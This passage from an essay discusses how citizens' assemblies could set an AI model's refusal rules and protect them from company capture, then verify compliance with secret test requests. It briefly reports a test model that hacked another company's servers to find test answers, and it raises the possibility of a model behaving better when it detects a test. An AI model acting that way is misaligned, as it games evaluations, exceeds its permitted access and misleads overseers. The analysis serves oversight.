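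A more ambitious safeguard is to have different people set the agenda, write the proposals and make the decision. *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) proposes dividing lawmaking among several bodies drawn by lot. newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition* describes the plan's Agenda Council, whose members would serve paid three-year terms and decide which topics needed new laws. In a blog discussion, *Cammack* (2018), Bouricius adds that anyone should be able to suggest proposals, one group should discuss and refine them, and a final group should only listen to the arguments and vote in secret.

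In the refusals example, the 100 people would be this final group. The company would find it harder to control the result through just one body, but the organisers would have to recruit and support three. The Agenda Council would draw only from interested people, so it would probably attract campaigners and AI workers, and lobbyists would have three years to get to know its members. Its staff might gradually take over its work, as the secretariat did in East Belgium. Athens protected its juries by assigning jurors to courts on the day of the trial, but people assigned that way would have little time to learn about AI.

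The company also has most of the technical information. One of its engineers might tell members that the model can't distinguish a nurse asking about lethal doses from a poisoner. If opposing sides could call witnesses and question each other's witnesses, someone would at least challenge this claim. That would require more sessions, and money for groups that couldn't afford to prepare. Organisers would also have to decide who the sides were. Child-safety groups might want more refusals and free-speech groups fewer, and both might distrust the company. If the organisers recognised only two sides, the company could lobby to have a mild critic chosen as its opponent.

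Critics may not know enough to contradict the engineer. Tang's *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) gives an example. A model that OpenAI was testing hacked into another company's servers to find the answers to its test. OpenAI admitted in its report that cheating had happened before, but Tang says the problem became known only after it had harmed an outside company. Opposing witnesses would therefore need help from evaluators who had access to the model but weren't chosen by its developer.

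If the company's own model facilitates the discussion, company staff could slant the model's instructions. Organisers could publish every briefing, prompt and edit, with the name of the person responsible. Some material would have to stay private, such as members' personal remarks and detailed examples of dangerous requests, but a small outside panel could inspect it. Somebody would have to read all this material, and as with the Swiss and Edinburgh reports, outsiders still wouldn't learn which experts the organisers had left out.

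A company that pays for the assembly month by month can threaten to stop paying. It could instead put the whole budget into a trust before recruitment began, with no right to take it back. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests going further and funding a separate expert group to commission discussions of AI from existing bodies, such as a standing climate assembly. A major drawback of the trust is that the company could not stop a badly run process. The company might also keep some influence, because the trustees and contractors might still hope for more of its money next year.

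After the assembly ended, the company could adopt only the rules that were convenient and call the rest impractical. It could promise in advance to answer every recommendation within 60 days and give its reasons. That would be easy to do, but the company could still dismiss a recommendation as "technically infeasible" if nobody could check the claim. An outside evaluator could check it, and could also examine the recruitment and the briefings. The evaluator would need access from the start and the right to publish without the company's approval. Even then, an evaluator who hoped for more work in a small field might be lenient.

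### How well tested the safeguards are

In the table, "tested" means that researchers have recorded how a safeguard worked in a real assembly. "Partly tested" means that experience or experiments support part of the safeguard. "Only argued for" means that the cases discussed here provide no evidence that the safeguard limits steering, even if organisers have used something similar.

| Safeguard | Grade | Evidence |
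|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies for agenda, proposal and decision | Partly tested | East Belgium separates the first two, but parliament makes the decision |
| Members' right to reword the question | Only argued for | Citizens in East Belgium word their own questions but don't have to overrule a company |
| Witnesses named by opposing sides | Partly tested | Courts use the method, and research in psychology shows that opposing messages can offset each other |
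| Money held outside the commissioning body | Only argued for | Foundations paid in Snohomish County, but nobody measured the effect |
| Published briefings, prompts and edits | Partly tested | Published drafts let outsiders trace changes to Ireland's abortion ballot, which involved no AI prompts |
| Duty to answer with reasons | Tested | Authorities in East Belgium responded to 45 recommendations, but researchers still found it hard to identify cherry-picking |
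| Outside evaluation | Partly tested | Academic observers in East Belgium helped expose a facilitator who steered the discussion |

The only safeguard graded "tested" had disappointing results, so a high grade doesn't mean a safeguard works well. A critic replied to Bouricius in 2018 that the multi-body scheme had never been tried. East Belgium has since tried part of it, but with much less at stake than an AI company's revenue.

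### What two sets of standards would miss

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework rates how much power an organisation has given up. At L0 the company decides alone, and at L1 it consults the 100 members but uses their advice as it likes. At L2 the members' rules take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them under a procedure or criteria it fixed in advance. At L3 it has no veto over feasible rules. At L4 the company commits to convening binding assemblies whenever a set condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model. At L5 democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

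Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's 2023 exercise at L1. They say it could have been L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit and accept the public's principles. They rate Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, even though Meta didn't design the board to represent the public.

A high level therefore does not guarantee a good process. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately with a Democratic System Card, whose 13 headings include how well informed members are and how well the process resists manipulation. They warn that giving more power to a poor process can bind a company to a bad decision. Capture creates the opposite problem, because a company that had slanted an L3 assembly could get the rules it wanted and say it had no choice.

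The OECD's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* cover purpose, accountability, transparency, representativeness, inclusiveness, information, group deliberation, time, integrity, privacy and evaluation. In the chapter that sets them out, Chwalisz explains that the OECD based them on data about past processes and the advice of leading practitioners. They are a good guide to what experienced organisers recommend, but most haven't been tested in experiments. They are written for public authorities. A company could publicly commit to responding to an assembly's recommendations, as the principles call for, but it wouldn't face voters if it broke that commitment.

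With all the safeguards above, the refusals assembly would probably do well on both sets of standards, but it might also do well if the company had quietly removed an inconvenient expert before anyone published the list. Another OECD report, *Preventing Policy Capture*, deals with this threat more directly. It recommends transparency, accountability, involving groups with opposing interests, and adopting integrity policies within organisations. For example, the company could bar employees whose bonuses depend on the launch from briefing members.

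The System Card asks whether a company can technically bind itself to a decision and whether outsiders monitor what it does. These are the right questions, but answering them requires testing the model.

### Checking whether the model follows the rules

Even if the company accepts every rule, its staff have to turn the rules into training material and train the model. They may also add filters and hidden instructions. Members can't easily tell whether the finished system follows a rule, and the company may not know either. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

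Members could check the model's behaviour without understanding how the company trained it. Before training began, they and the opposing witnesses would write about 500 sample requests. Each request would go to nine members, who would independently mark whether the adopted rules required the model to refuse it. That would take 4,500 judgements, or 45 per member. An outside evaluator would keep only the requests on which at least eight of the nine agreed, ideally leaving about 200 that the model should refuse and 200 that it should answer.

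The evaluator would keep the requests secret so that the company couldn't train the model on them. After the release, the evaluator would send them from ordinary customer accounts, in case the company had supplied a better-behaved version for testing. It would send each request several times because a model's answers vary. The assembly would set the pass mark in advance, perhaps 95% for each group of requests. A single combined mark would be less informative, since a model that refused everything would still get half the answers right.

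A high score could still be misleading. The old and new rules might call for different answers to only 40 of the 400 requests, because almost any set of rules would forbid helping someone build a bomb. A model that still followed the old rules perfectly would then score 90%. The evaluator should therefore report the results for those 40 separately and compare them with the previous model's.

Each important rule also needs enough test requests to reveal occasional violations. A model that breaks a rule 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting through ten requests without a violation (0.9¹⁰), but less than a 5% chance of getting through 29. Testing 40 rules with 29 requests each would take more than 1,000 requests, so members would have to choose which rules to test most thoroughly. An oversight jury could settle disputes about whether a reply broke a rule.

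This check is supported only by argument, not by evidence. A model might detect that the requests are a test and behave better than usual, or real users might phrase their requests in ways nobody had thought of. The check would still at least give members a result they could understand and the company couldn't easily rewrite.

The model may also change before the members finish deliberating. Commissioning and recruitment alone take months, and Kornbluh reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* recommends standing assemblies, which could respond faster but would share the weaknesses of a long-serving Agenda Council.

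Rules about behaviour can outlast a particular model, so the evaluator could test each new release with fresh requests and reconvene the assembly only when necessary, for instance when a model fails a test or has a new ability that the rules didn't cover. The old model might only have been able to explain how to break into a computer, while the new one could do it. The company would have an incentive to say that nothing important had changed, so the evaluator should have the power to reconvene the assembly without the company's permission.
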